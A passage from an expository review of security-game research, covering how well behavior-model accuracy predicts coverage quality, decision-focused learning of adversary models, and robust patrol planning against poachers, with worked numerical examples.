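Researchers often choose the behavior model that predicts attacks most accurately, assuming it will also yield the best coverage. Ford and colleagues tested this assumption in *Beware the Soothsayer*. They use the term "predictive reliability" for the link between a model's accuracy and the value of the coverage built on it.

They began with Nguyen and colleagues' data from the game with 24 gates. For 11 sets of payoffs, they checked how accurately QR and SUQR predicted attacks under three coverages designed by other methods. The more accurate model had also produced the better coverage against people in 91% of the comparisons when they measured accuracy by the largest error at any gate, and in 85% when they used the average error.

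Next, they ran a new experiment with network security games. The attacker travels along a network of roads to one of three destinations, worth 3, 5 or 8 points, and the defender places checkpoints on some of the roads. An attack fails if the chosen path includes a checkpoint. The analysis included 394 people, each of whom played 15 networks against coverage generated by a single method. The models were QR, SUQR and two extensions of SUQR that also include path length or how many roads meet along the path.

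For each network and each set of responses, Ford and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' prediction errors and the defender's payoffs from the coverages optimized against those models. A negative correlation means that models with smaller errors gave better coverages. Predictive reliability, the share of these correlations below −0.70, was between 22% and 24%, depending on the error measure.

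The drop from 91% to about 23% exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of game. With two models, the correlation is always either −1 or 1, so accuracy would appear reliable half the time even if it were unrelated to the defender's payoff. Most of the network tests compared six models, and six unrelated pairs of numbers have a correlation below −0.70 only about 6% of the time. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the defender's payoff in the networks, but probably better than chance.

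The link is weak partly because the test measured a model's accuracy under one coverage and its payoff under another. More responses of the same kind would probably not have helped, since errors had leveled off for most of the models by the time the training data included 33 people.

The variety of the data seems to have mattered more. Ford and colleagues fitted some models to responses under maximin coverage and others to responses under a coverage optimized against one of the extended models, with about 47 people in each training set. They measured the exposed attack surface by counting the different combinations of reward and coverage in each network. The total over all 15 networks was 50 under maximin and 86 under the other coverage. In 11 of the networks, maximin made every path to the same destination equally risky, so the attackers had only three distinct options. The models fitted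 to the more varied responses had about twice the predictive reliability.

This comparison involves only two training sets, and part of the doubling could be due to chance. Ford and colleagues fitted four models to the maximin data but only three to the more varied data, and a strong correlation is more likely to arise by chance with fewer models. For unrelated numbers, the chance of a correlation below −0.70 is 15% with four models and 25% with three.

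The researchers also looked for features of the networks that made accuracy a poor guide. Network size did not matter. Accuracy was a less reliable guide in networks with both few junctions between start and destination and few roads leaving the starting points. But they found this pattern after trying many other features, so it needs testing on new networks.

### Thin data, a wrong formula or a learning opponent

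A coverage can disappoint because the defender has too little data, because its formula is wrong, or because the attackers have changed their behavior since the last round. The last explanation doesn't apply to the network experiment, because each person took part only once and learned whether the attacks had succeeded only at the end. Too few responses is also an unlikely cause, since the errors had leveled off. The remaining causes are too little variety in the coverages and a wrong formula. They are hard to separate, because how varied the coverages need to be depends on whether the formula is right.

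The poaching experiments separate the causes less clearly. By the fourth round, P-SUQR had more attacks to learn from and more varied coverages, and the players had more experience. Its recovery suggests that the formula could be useful with better data, but does not show whether the extra attacks or the added variety made the difference. Kar's controlled test shows that people respond strongly to success and failure, but not that this response caused P-SUQR's loss in the second round. A coverage that left valuable cells exposed could have failed against new players too.

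Researchers could check this by showing P-SUQR's second-round coverage to new players. If the new players attacked the same cells as the returning players, memory could not be the main cause. To test the effect of variety, the researchers could divide the 48 or so first-round players among several coverages and fit the model to the same total number of choices. A park service could similarly use several coverages close to maximin in its first season. It would give up some protection, but probably far less than P-SUQR lost in a single round.

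## Simulation: training the predictor for the decision it serves

In Ford and colleagues' network experiment, the most accurate behavior model often failed to produce the best coverage. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) cite this finding in *Decision-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* as a reason to stop training for accuracy. They instead adjust the behavior model until the coverage optimized against it earns as much as possible in past games. This method is decision-focused learning, which the longer version of the study calls game-focused learning.

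Researchers had already trained predictors for the decision outside games. In a budget allocation problem in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), two networks trained this way had the largest squared errors of all the models but gave the best allocations. A security game is harder because the attacker reacts to the decision, so past data do not show what a different decision would have earned.

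### Equally accurate models, unequal losses

In the three-target example from the first section, an analyst who valued the third target at 0 instead of 0.2 still found the best coverage. The error is harmless because half a guard at each of the other two targets is enough to make them no more attractive than the third. With the first two estimates at 0.5, any estimate of the third up to 0.25 would give the same coverage.

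Perrault and colleagues then work out how far equally accurate models can differ when there are two targets, one guard and a rational attacker. The attacker's values for the targets, z₀ and z₁, add up to one, and z₀ is the larger. If the defender's estimates also add up to one, overestimating one target's value by ε means underestimating the other's by ε, so only two pairs of estimates share the same squared error. In both cases, the defender covers each target with a probability equal to its estimated value, and the attacker attacks the target the defender undervalued.

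Suppose first that the defender values both targets at 1. It loses z₁ + ε if it underrated the attacker's favorite and z₀ + ε if it underrated the other target, so the larger loss exceeds the smaller by a factor of

(z₀ + ε) / (z₁ + ε)

If the game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker's gains are the defender's losses, the two losses are (z₁ + ε)z₀ and (z₀ + ε)z₁. It is then better to underrate the less valuable target. With true values of 0.8 and 0.2 and an error of 0.1, the formulas give:

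| Estimated values | Target attacked | Loss, equal defender values | Loss, zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | First | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | Second | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (correct) | First | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Training for accuracy does not favor the first row over the second, even though the second triples the loss when the defender values both targets equally.

The optimizer's curse also appears in this example. If the defender values both targets equally and estimates the attacker's values as 0.7 and 0.3, it expects to lose 0.3 and does. If it estimates them as 0.9 and 0.1, it expects the attacker to choose the heavily guarded first target, so it expects to lose 0.1 but loses 0.9. When both errors are equally likely, the predicted loss averages 0.2 and the actual loss averages 0.6, even though the estimates are unbiased.

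A further theorem extends the zero-sum result to attackers who follow QR, but only if they are close to rational. For ε = 0.1, the defender can lose as much as 0.045 compared with the best coverage, provided λ is at least about 120. The people in the gate games had a λ of about 0.76 with payoffs of up to 10, which corresponds to 7.6 on this scale. The theorem therefore has little bearing on such players, though they may still cause the defender losses.

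### Training through the defender's decision

The defender has records of many past games and now has to protect new targets with different features, much as a park service might use patrols of a small area to plan for the whole park. Perrault and colleagues use a version of SUQR in which a neural network computes each target's appeal, φ, from its features yᵢ:

qᵢ(x) = exp(wxᵢ + φ(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(wxⱼ + φ(yⱼ))

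For each training game, the program predicts the appeal of every target and searches for the best coverage against the resulting model. It then estimates what this coverage would have earned against the recorded attackers. It computes how a small change in the network's weights would alter that estimate, and changes the weights in the direction that raises it. The two-stage approach leaves the search out of training.

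The final step multiplies three rates of change: how the estimated payoff changes with the coverage, how the coverage changes with the predicted attacks, and how those predictions change with the network's weights. The second rate is hard to obtain because the coverage comes from a search rather than a simple formula, and the function being searched can have several peaks.

Perrault and colleagues solve this by looking only at the peak that the search found. Near that peak, they replace the defender's objective with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature. It is easy to compute the best point of a quadratic and how that point moves when the predictions change. They prove that, except in rare borderline cases, this gives the correct rate of change for the original peak.

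With one variable, the calculation is short. If x* minimizes a loss L(x, c), where c is a prediction, a small change in c moves x* at the rate

dx*/dc = −(∂²L/∂x∂c) / (∂²L/∂x²)

In the two-site deterrence example from the theory section, with the true weight of −4, increasing A's appeal by 0.1 raises A's best coverage by about 0.6 percentage points. The calculation does not show whether a larger change in the predictions would make a different peak the best one. Training can therefore settle on a coverage that is better than nearby values but not the best overall.

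### What another coverage would have earned

A training game contains attacks under one coverage, but the program has to score a different one, so the score is a counterfactual estimate of what would have happened. SUQR makes this estimate possible because coverage and appeal are separate terms in its formula. If w is known, the defender can subtract the effect of the old coverage from the recorded attack frequencies and add the effect of the new one.

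Suppose that two sites had coverages of 70% and 30%, and that 40% of the attacks fell on the first. With w = −4, the old coverage lowered the first site's score by 1.6 relative to the second. The logarithm of the observed odds is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, so the first site's appeal must be 1.19 higher than the second's. With equal coverage, the first site would draw 77% of the attacks. If w were −8, the same records would imply a share of 94%.

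The method needs attackers whose choices vary. A perfectly rational attacker would keep hitting his favorite target, so the records would not show how he ranks the others. Perrault and colleagues point out that the attacker's randomness helps the defender here, although it usually makes planning harder.

These counterfactual estimates are somewhat biased when they are based on few attacks, although the workshop paper calls them unbiased. For example, if two equally attractive sites had equal past coverage, w = −4, and the defender moves to coverages of 80% and 20%, the first site should draw 8.3% of attacks. Estimates based on five recorded attacks average 13.2%, so they understate how many attackers would switch to the poorly guarded site. An estimate based on a single recorded attack would put every future attack at the same site, whatever the coverage.

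Targets with no recorded attacks cause a related problem. Taken literally, the formula gives them an appeal of minus infinity, so no reduction in coverage could attract an attacker to them. Five attacks on 24 targets leave at least 19 targets with no recorded attacks, and Perrault and colleagues describe no correction for this. Training on many games should reduce the problem, because the network has to apply one rule to all the games, and a target that was not attacked in one game may resemble a target that was attacked in another.

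### Simulated attackers

The simulated games had either 8 targets and three guards or 24 targets and nine guards. Each target had 100 random features, from which randomly generated networks computed its value to each side. The standard setting had 50 training games, with five attacks each, and 50 test games. Perrault and colleagues report 28 trials per setting in the paper but 60 in the supplement.

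The simulation compared game-focused learning with a two-stage network of the same size. It also included a tuned two-stage version that guarded against overfitting in two standard ways, by switching off random parts of the network during training and by stopping training when results on separate validation data stopped improving. A baseline without learning, which assumed that the attacker valued all targets equally, lost 2.5 on average with 8 targets and 4.2 with 24.

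Game-focused learning usually earned the most, especially with many features, few training games or few attacks per game. The tuned two-stage method did better with few features, and it caught up as the number of attacks grew. With 8 targets, the difference between the two methods was statistically significant at 10 attacks per game but not at 12 or more. With 24 targets, it was significant at 10 but not at 14 or 18. Perrault and colleagues say they chose the parameters to illustrate the differences between the approaches, so the results do not show how often a defender would benefit.

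Greater accuracy did not bring a higher payoff within the two-stage approach either. The untuned version predicted test attacks more accurately than the tuned version but gave much worse coverage. The tuned version's precautions may have kept its network from making the extreme predictions that a search would exploit, much as shrinkage does. Simpler changes to an ordinary two-stage model may therefore provide part of the improvement that game-focused learning offers over it.

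### Recorded human choices

For a test closer to real behavior, Perrault and colleagues used choices that Nguyen and colleagues had collected from online players. The data covered 44 games with 8 targets and 44 with 24 targets, with 30 to 45 recorded attacks per game. The network was much smaller, and its four features per target were each side's reward and penalty.

Game-focused learning had its largest advantage over the tuned two-stage method at five training attacks per game with 8 targets, where it earned 28% more, and at one training attack per game with 24 targets, where it earned 66% more. These percentages apparently refer to the improvement over the baseline without learning, since Perrault and colleagues plot the results that way. If so, a large percentage can amount to only a few points when the two-stage method barely beats the baseline.

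The supplement reports how likely differences at least this large would be if the methods were equally good:

| Training attacks per game | p-value, 8 targets | p-value, 24 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.0040 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.0023 |

Neither headline gain is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The smaller percentage gains with 24 targets are better supported, while the evidence for 8 targets is weak. Game-focused learning did worse with 8 targets and fewer than ten training games, but gained as much as 33% with 20 training games. All the trials for each game size draw on the same 44 games, so the p-values do not measure how much the results would vary with new players.

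The larger difficulty is that nobody played against the new coverages. To score one, the researchers fitted the appeal of each target to the attacks recorded in the test game under the old coverage, then used SUQR to calculate how the players would have responded to the new one. The defender's score therefore came from a model-based evaluation that used the same formula as the training.

The formula used a coverage weight of −8.23, which every method received in advance. Perrault and colleagues credit this number to Nguyen and colleagues, whose own refitted weight for the 24-gate game was −15.29. If −15.29 is closer to the truth, the 24-target test evaluated the coverages against attackers much less sensitive to guards than the actual players were. This could have favored either method. The researchers could have settled the question by showing the new coverages to new players, as the earlier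 laboratory studies did.

### Three explanations for the gain

In Perrault and colleagues' tests on human data, game-focused learning predicted attacks less well than the two-stage method. Its cross-entropy was 2–20% higher. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the attack that occurred, so higher is worse. According to the workshop paper, the researchers measured it under the same defender strategy that had generated the training data. The result therefore does not show which model would predict better under the coverages that the defender ends up choosing.

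Their second idea was that game-focused learning handles uncertainty about the attacker better. They expected its advantage to be larger in trials where the two-stage model's cross-entropy was high, which they took as a sign of uncertainty. In simulations with 24 targets and 100 training games, the advantage was instead larger where the cross-entropy was low.

This test is less decisive than it looks, because cross-entropy mixes uncertainty about the attacker with the attacker's own randomness. Even a perfect model has a cross-entropy of 3.18 when attacks are spread evenly over 24 targets, but 0.69 when they are split evenly between two. A low value may therefore mean that a few targets draw most of the attacks. Uncertainty about the attacker could still matter, but game-focused learning also did best with a few dominant targets in another of the researchers' comparisons.

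The evidence supported the third explanation, that game-focused learning makes smaller errors where they matter more. For each target, the researchers compared the error in the predicted attack probability with the target's predicted contribution to the defender's payoff. Under game-focused learning, targets with larger contributions had smaller errors, while the two-stage model's errors did not vary with contribution. This pattern fits the three-target example, but it is a correlation, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the change in errors.

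### What happens to the optimizer's curse

Game-focused learning can reduce regret because, between two equally accurate models, it selects the one that leads to a better choice. The chosen coverage may still be worth less than the defender expects, depending on the estimates used in training.

The two-site defender who learned a deterrence weight of −8 instead of −4 shows why. Even with many recorded attacks under equal coverage, game-focused training would use the same wrong weight to estimate what other coverages would have earned. It would therefore produce the same coverage as the two-stage approach, and the defender would lose just as much.

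This error could not arise in Perrault and colleagues' simulations, because they set the weight to −4 and gave it to every method. They argue that a defender can learn the weight quickly by trying different coverages on the same targets, and their simulated estimates converged quickly. A park with only one recorded coverage cannot learn the weight this way. They also assume that the weight carries over to other games against the same attacker, but Nguyen and colleagues found different weights for players facing 8 and 24 gates.

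Even with the right weight, the training score is an estimate, and training selects the network weights that maximize it. The leader who posted a guard at whichever of two sites had suffered more of five recorded attacks did the same on a small scale. In the larger simulations, a network with roughly 20,000 weights learned from about 250 attacks, so it could easily fit chance patterns in the data. The workshop paper recommends controlling the model's complexity for this reason.

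*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) shows such overfitting in a toy problem without a follower. In some runs, training eliminated one type of decision from the training cases, but that decision usually still appeared in the validation cases. The model had learned which answers suited the training cases without learning a rule that generalized. A penalty on the predicted costs reduced this overfitting.

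Perrault and colleagues compare methods on separate test games, so their results do not include the inflated training score. A defender using the method would also need to test its coverage on separate games before quoting a value for it. The defender should not take that value from the trained behavior model, because training improves the choice of coverage without requiring the model to predict the coverage's value correctly. Testing on separate games removes the optimism that comes from fitting the training data, but it does not remove an error in w that also enters the test score.

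### Attackers on a network

Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models*, extended the method to network games like those in Ford and colleagues' experiment, with smuggling as their main motivation. Earlier models treated every complete path as a separate option, but a network can have an enormous number of paths. Wang and colleagues model one move at a time. At junction u, the attacker moves to v with a probability proportional to

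exp(−ωxᵤᵥ − ηrᵥ + Φᵥ)

Here xᵤᵥ is the coverage of the edge, or road, from u to v, rᵥ is the risk the attacker expects beyond v, and Φᵥ is the appeal of v. A graph neural network computes the appeal from the features of v and the junctions around it. In the experiments, η was zero, so the simulated attackers did not look beyond the next edge for checkpoints.

Training through the defender's decision becomes slow on a network because every edge has its own coverage. Wang and colleagues updated a random block of edges at each step and held the coverage of the others fixed. This made larger networks feasible but reduced solution quality somewhat, because each block gives only an approximate training direction. They then added the ordinary prediction loss to the objective and reduced its weight by 5% after each round of training. The prediction loss helps training escape poor local solutions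 early on, and the defender's payoff dominates later.

The original method could handle 40 junctions within the 48-hour limit, but the block version handled 80. On two types of random network, the version with both changes had significantly lower regret than the two-stage method. The advantage was larger in bigger networks and when the researchers added more noise to the features.

Wang and colleagues measured this regret against behavior reconstructed from sampled attacks, not against the simulated attacker that produced them. They generated 100 attacks for each network, counted how often the attacker took each edge from each junction, and treated these frequencies as the true behavior, reasoning that a real defender would have only such records. But the true attacker is available in a simulation, so they could have used it for the final score. Their printed formula for the reconstructed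 behavior also has no term for coverage, so it does not show how the attacker would react to new checkpoints. The results are good evidence that the method optimizes this score on larger networks, but weaker evidence that it finds better checkpoints.

### When training for accuracy works better

Outside games, *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows that, with enough data, fitting the model first and optimizing afterwards has lower regret if the family of models contains the truth, while choosing the model by its decisions works better if it does not. Fitting uses the data efficiently when the model family is correct. An incorrect model has to make errors somewhere, and decision-focused learning can move them to where they do less harm.

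Real models are always somewhat wrong, so Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied the range between these cases in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They find that large regrets are rarer with the integrated approach when the model is clearly misspecified, but can be rarer with the traditional approach when the model is nearly correct. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), a survey, adds a practical reason for the second result. Decision-focused methods often have to train with approximate gradients, because a small change in a prediction usually doesn't change the best decision at all.

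The results of Perrault and colleagues partly fit this pattern. In the simulations, the attackers followed the formula that the defender was fitting, and the two-stage method caught up with game-focused learning as the data grew. It did not catch up with the human data, and Perrault and colleagues suggest that the players responded to things outside the model, such as a target's position on the screen. However, game-focused learning also did better in the simulations when data were scarce, even though the formula was correct. Large-sample theory does not explain this, so the small number of attacks probably matters apart from any error in the formula.

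Elmachtoub and colleagues also derive a guarantee for the integrated approach. Its regret exceeds that of the best model in the family by at most a term proportional to √(q/n), where q is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of observations, plus

2B · √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

B is the range of possible costs and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With costs between 0 and 10, 50 observations and δ = 0.05, this second term alone is 3.8. The guarantee assumes that the decision does not affect the data, so each observation gives the cost of every decision. A leader facing a follower who responds to its commitment does not have such data, and would need further assumptions even to calculate the training score.

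### Changed conditions and rare large losses

Training a model for one decision can also leave it poorly suited to another. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) trained models to find the shortest path across a grid, then swapped the start and the destination. Existing decision-focused methods did much worse after the swap, and the paper suggests that they had memorized good paths instead of learning edge costs. Ordinary training on squared error appeared the most robust, since it had treated all edges equally. The paper's own method degraded least among the decision-focused ones.

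A defender could face a similar problem if it lost a guard or had to protect a new area. A game-focused model may have learned little about targets that did not affect the old decision, and one of them could matter under the new constraints. In the three-target example, the analyst who put the third target's value at 0 would still leave it unguarded if the defender got a second guard, although the best coverage would then include it. A defender that expects its resources to change could train on games with different numbers of guards, or keep a separate model fitted for accuracy.

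Several recent methods try to prepare for worse conditions than those in the training data. *3D-Learning* (2026) optimizes decisions for the worst case within a set of possible data distributions, which it constructs with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates new examples. It still assumes that the set includes the distribution that actually occurs. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) minimizes average regret over the worst cases instead of all cases. This suits a defender who fears one disastrous season more than several mediocre ones, but with 50 training games, a score based on the worst tenth would use only five games and be very noisy.

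Protecting against high costs is also different from protecting against bad decisions. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) tested a method designed to limit the worst-case cost on contaminated data. Its regret varied between 38 and 85, with peaks above 100. The method treated every part of the cost as equally important, including parts that did not affect the choice. For such cases, the paper recommends the simpler approach of decision-focused training with a small penalty on the size of the model's coefficients.

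None of these tests included a follower who reacts to the decision. A set of alternative data distributions could cover changes in where animals live or what poachers are paid, but the defender also causes a change itself when attackers respond to its new coverage. To prepare for that, the defender would have to include different responses in the set, such as a range of values for w.

### Predicting what the attacker already knows

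*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) does study a follower who reacts. A ranger predicts where elephants will be and commits to a patrol strategy. Poachers see the strategy and the elephants' actual locations, then choose the best place to attack. The ranger therefore knows how the poachers decide but not what the targets are worth, whereas Perrault and colleagues' defender knows its own payoffs and has to learn the attacker's behavior.

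Handina and colleagues prove that a more accurate prediction can give the defender a lower payoff. One reason is that a small change in patrols can make the attackers switch targets. In a class of games with two options on each side, at least 35% of randomly chosen strategies lie within 1/(2N) of a point where the follower's best response changes, where N is the number of options. With ten options the share is at least 48%, and the lower bound approaches 51% as N grows.

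They also prove that in some games a wrong prediction leads to a better decision than the correct one. This cannot happen if the leader optimizes its commitment correctly and the follower responds and breaks ties as the leader assumed, because the commitment based on the correct prediction is then by definition the best for the true state. It can happen if the leader uses a different rule, such as playing its strategy from a game where both sides move at once, because a wrong prediction may then push it toward a better commitment by accident. For the patrol problem, the result is a warning about the rule that turns predictions into decisions, and gives no reason to prefer false predictions in general.

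The experiments used GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park, Namibia, and passenger numbers from 123 subway stations in Manhattan. Four networks were trained to predict the value at risk in each cell of a grid. The first was trained only for accuracy. The second was too, but only versions that improved the defender's payoff on held-out data were kept. The third was trained directly on the payoff. The fourth was trained alternately on accuracy and payoff, also with a check on the held-out data.

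| Training | Elephants: payoff | Elephants: prediction error | Subway: payoff | Subway: prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.83 | 0.11 | −13.6 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy with payoff checks | −0.79 | 0.12 | −13.2 | 0.56 |
| Payoff | −0.40 | 0.43 | −12.8 | 1.10 |
| Alternating, with payoff checks | −0.17 | 0.46 | −12.6 | 0.74 |

In the elephant game, the alternating method reduced the defender's loss by 79%, although its predictions were about four times less accurate. In the subway game, it reduced the loss by about 8%. Training on the payoff alone was unreliable in the elephant game, where its results varied far more across the five runs than any other method's.

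The test data came from real elephants and passengers, so these gains are more than a repeat of the training score. But the attackers were assumed to be perfectly rational. Poachers who know less about the elephants or respond less sharply to patrols might attack elsewhere, which could change the ranking of the methods.

Checking candidates on held-out data is the part of this method most relevant to the optimizer's curse. Handina and colleagues state that, with K candidates, the selected one is within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ if the held-out set has at least 2 log(2K/δ)/ε² cases. For payoffs between 0 and 1, 50 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,520 cases. The calculation treats the candidates as independent of the held-out data, but the algorithm starts each new candidate from the winner of the previous checks on those same data, so a strict guarantee would need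 more cases. The winner's score is also the highest of many estimates, so the defender needs fresh data to learn what its patrols will achieve.

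## Patrol planning under uncertain predictions, in simulation and in the field

Decision-focused learning changes how the defender trains its behavior model, but the planner still treats each prediction as certain. A defender can instead account for uncertainty by averaging over plausible models, guarding against the worst model in a set, minimizing the largest regret, or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

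### Four schedules and three models

Suppose a park service has to choose one of four patrol schedules, and three models of poacher behavior fit its records. The service gives model M1 a probability of 60%, and M2 and M3 20% each. The first three columns of numbers, which are invented, show how many animals each schedule would save per month if that model were correct.

| Schedule | M1 | M2 | M3 | Average | Lowest | Largest regret | Average minus one standard deviation |
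|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 6.4 | 0 | 7 | 1.9 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.8 | 3 | 4 | 4.1 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 3 | 5.2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The two-stage approach uses only M1, the most plausible model, so it picks A and predicts 10 animals. If v(x, m) is the value of schedule x when model m is correct, and p(m) is the model's probability, the four alternatives are:

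| Method | Objective | Choice | Animals given up if M1 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Maximize Σₘ p(m)v(x, m) | B | 1 |
| Worst case | Maximize minₘ v(x, m) | D | 5 |
| Minimax regret | Minimize maxₘ [maxᵧ v(y, m) − v(x, m)] | C | 3 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | Maximize average − β × standard deviation | C | 3 |

All four methods rule out A because its high value depends on a single model, but they give different guarantees about the schedule they choose. If the probabilities are right, averaging has no expected disappointment, for the same reason as Bayesian shrinkage. The worst-case method guarantees that the park will save at least five animals if the correct model is on the list. Minimax regret guarantees only that no other schedule would have saved over three animals more. With the penalty, the planner picks B if β is below about 0.26 and D if it is above about 1.17.

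None of the methods protects against an error that all three models share. For example, if every model assumes that poachers never enter from the north, the whole table may be wrong, including the column of lowest values.

### Averaging over poachers

Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, used averaging in the original version of PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security. They developed this patrol-planning system for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In place of one set of SUQR weights, they used a distribution f(ω) over the weights ω of different poachers. The planner then maximizes

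∫ U(x | ω) f(ω) dω

where U(x | ω) is the rangers' expected payoff from coverage x against a poacher with weights ω.

They tested the idea on choices by about 760 people who had each played 25 to 30 laboratory games. Fitting separate weights to each person raised the average log-likelihood of choices in the test data from −1.68 to −1.15, so the individual models gave a typical choice about 1.7 times the probability that the shared model did. In a park, however, rangers rarely learn who set a snare. Only poachers who are caught and confess provide data about individuals, so PAWS had to combine a few identified records with many anonymous ones.

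The distribution in this method describes differences between poachers, not the defender's doubt about which model is correct. The two can give the same average, but more records would reduce the defender's doubt without making poachers any more alike. The method also treats the estimated distribution as certain. In the repeated games of Kar and colleagues, a planner of this type did worse than plain maximin coverage.

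### The worst response within a margin

In *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* (2016), Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe object that averaging requires enough data to estimate the distribution. They also criticize an approach from *Addressing Scalability and Robustness in Security Games with Multiple Boundedly Rational Adversaries* (Brown, Haskell and Tambe, 2014), which is to prepare for the worst of several attacker types. They consider this approach too cautious, and it still needs an accurate model of each type.

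Their alternative uses one behavior model with a margin of error. The attacker chooses target i with probability Fᵢ / Σⱼ Fⱼ, where Fᵢ measures how attractive the target is under its current coverage. The defender knows only that Fᵢ lies between a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ, which can be further apart where data are scarcer. The defender then chooses the coverage that maximizes its expected value under the worst combination of attractiveness values within these limits.

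For a given coverage, the worst combination puts attractiveness at its upper limit for targets where an attack would cause a greater loss than the resulting average, and at its lower limit for the others. Searching over coverages is harder, and Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe do it approximately by replacing curves with short straight segments. Their two-page abstract reports no experiments.

The three-building example from the first section shows what the margin can do. There the defender assumed that the attacker followed QR, but he actually followed SUQR. Suppose the defender now allows every Fᵢ to be wrong by a certain factor in either direction:

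| Coverage of A, B, C | Predicted value | Worst case, factor of 1.5 | Worst case, factor of 3 | Realized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −3.93 | −4.36 | −4.99 | −4.78 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −4.11 | −4.47 | −4.80 | −4.09 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | −4.95 | −5.42 | −5.83 | −4.45 |

With a factor of 1.5, the defender still chooses the first coverage. With a factor of 3, it chooses the second and avoids the regret of 0.69. The wider margin helped here but guaranteed nothing, because the real attacker lies outside both sets. Including his response to the first coverage would take a factor of nearly 4. If the attacker had followed QR, the wider margin would have lowered the defender's payoff by 0.18. MATCH, the rule that Pita and colleagues tested in the laboratory, limits the same kind of loss without fitting a model.

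### A worst case over poaching maps

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) applies the worst-case idea to a much more flexible predictor. A diffusion model learns to generate plausible maps of poaching activity from features such as the previous month's patrols and the terrain. Its output is a probability distribution p over maps. The planner assumes that the true distribution τ is close to p and solves

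max over patrol plans π of min over τ of E[u(x, z)], subject to KL(τ ‖ p) ≤ ρ

Here x is a patrol drawn from the plan, z is a poaching map, and u is the defender's payoff. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far τ is from p. The worst distribution within the limit gives each map a probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(−γU(π, z))

where U(π, z) is the plan's expected payoff on that map. A larger γ shifts more probability to maps on which the plan does badly.

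Suppose the model assigns 90% probability to a map where the plan earns 10 and 10% to one where it earns 2. The predicted value is 9.2. With γ = 0.2, the probabilities become about 65% and 35%, and the value falls to 7.2. With γ = 0.5, the bad map's probability rises to 86% and the value falls to 3.1. A map with zero probability under the model stays at zero for any γ, so even extreme caution doesn't prepare the defender for it.

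The experiments used simulated data and poaching records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda from 2010 to 2021, with 31 test cases from the park. Across two data sets and two patrol budgets, the robust planner reduced average regret by 62% to 74% and the largest regret by 59% to 79%, compared with planning directly against the same diffusion model. The method did worse when γ was close to zero, as one would expect if the caution was useful, but also when γ was too large.

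Some of this gain may come from better randomization. The ordinary planner mixed five separately optimized patrols in equal proportions, while the robust planner computed the proportions. A simpler robust method, which also mixed five patrols equally, did significantly worse than the full robust planner.

The diffusion model was only slightly more accurate than older predictors, with a squared error of 23.46 compared with 24.40 for linear regression. The Ugandan test also relied on old records, which do not show where poachers would have gone under the new patrols. The planner accounts for last month's patrols, but it treats this month's poaching as independent of the patrol it is choosing.

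### Why regret is less cautious

A worst-case planner can assign its guards to a target where they achieve very little. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) illustrate this with one guard and three targets in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*. The attacker is perfectly rational, but the defender knows the attacker's payoffs only within wide ranges.

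| Target | Defender's payoff, guard there | Defender's payoff, no guard there | Worst-case coverage | Minimax-regret coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The worst-case planner puts the guard at target 1 permanently, because an unguarded attack there causes the largest loss. But the guard only reduces that loss from 7 to 6. If the attacker chooses target 2, the defender loses 6 when it could have gained 5, so its regret is 11. The minimax-regret coverage reduces the largest regret to 6.2, but it lowers the worst payoff from −6 to about −6.7, which occurs when the attacker chooses target 1.

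A defender that has to justify its decisions afterwards may prefer this criterion, since it limits how much better another choice would have been. But it doesn't directly estimate what the commitment will achieve. It can also select a commitment that does poorly under a pessimistic model, if no other commitment would have done much better.

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, extended minimax regret to patrols planned over several months. They first used seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park to study how poachers respond to patrols. For each cell of one square kilometer, they modeled the probability of detecting illegal activity as a logistic function of

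zᵢ + γaᵢ(t) + βaᵢ(t − 1)

The constant zᵢ is the cell's attractiveness, aᵢ(t) is current patrol effort, and aᵢ(t − 1) is past effort. The γ here measures how much current patrols help rangers find snares and is unrelated to the γ in the diffusion method. The estimates of β were negative, between −0.04 and −0.31, for all five combinations of time periods. When Xu and colleagues added past effort in neighboring cells, its coefficient was positive. They conclude that patrols deter poachers but also displace some of them to nearby areas.

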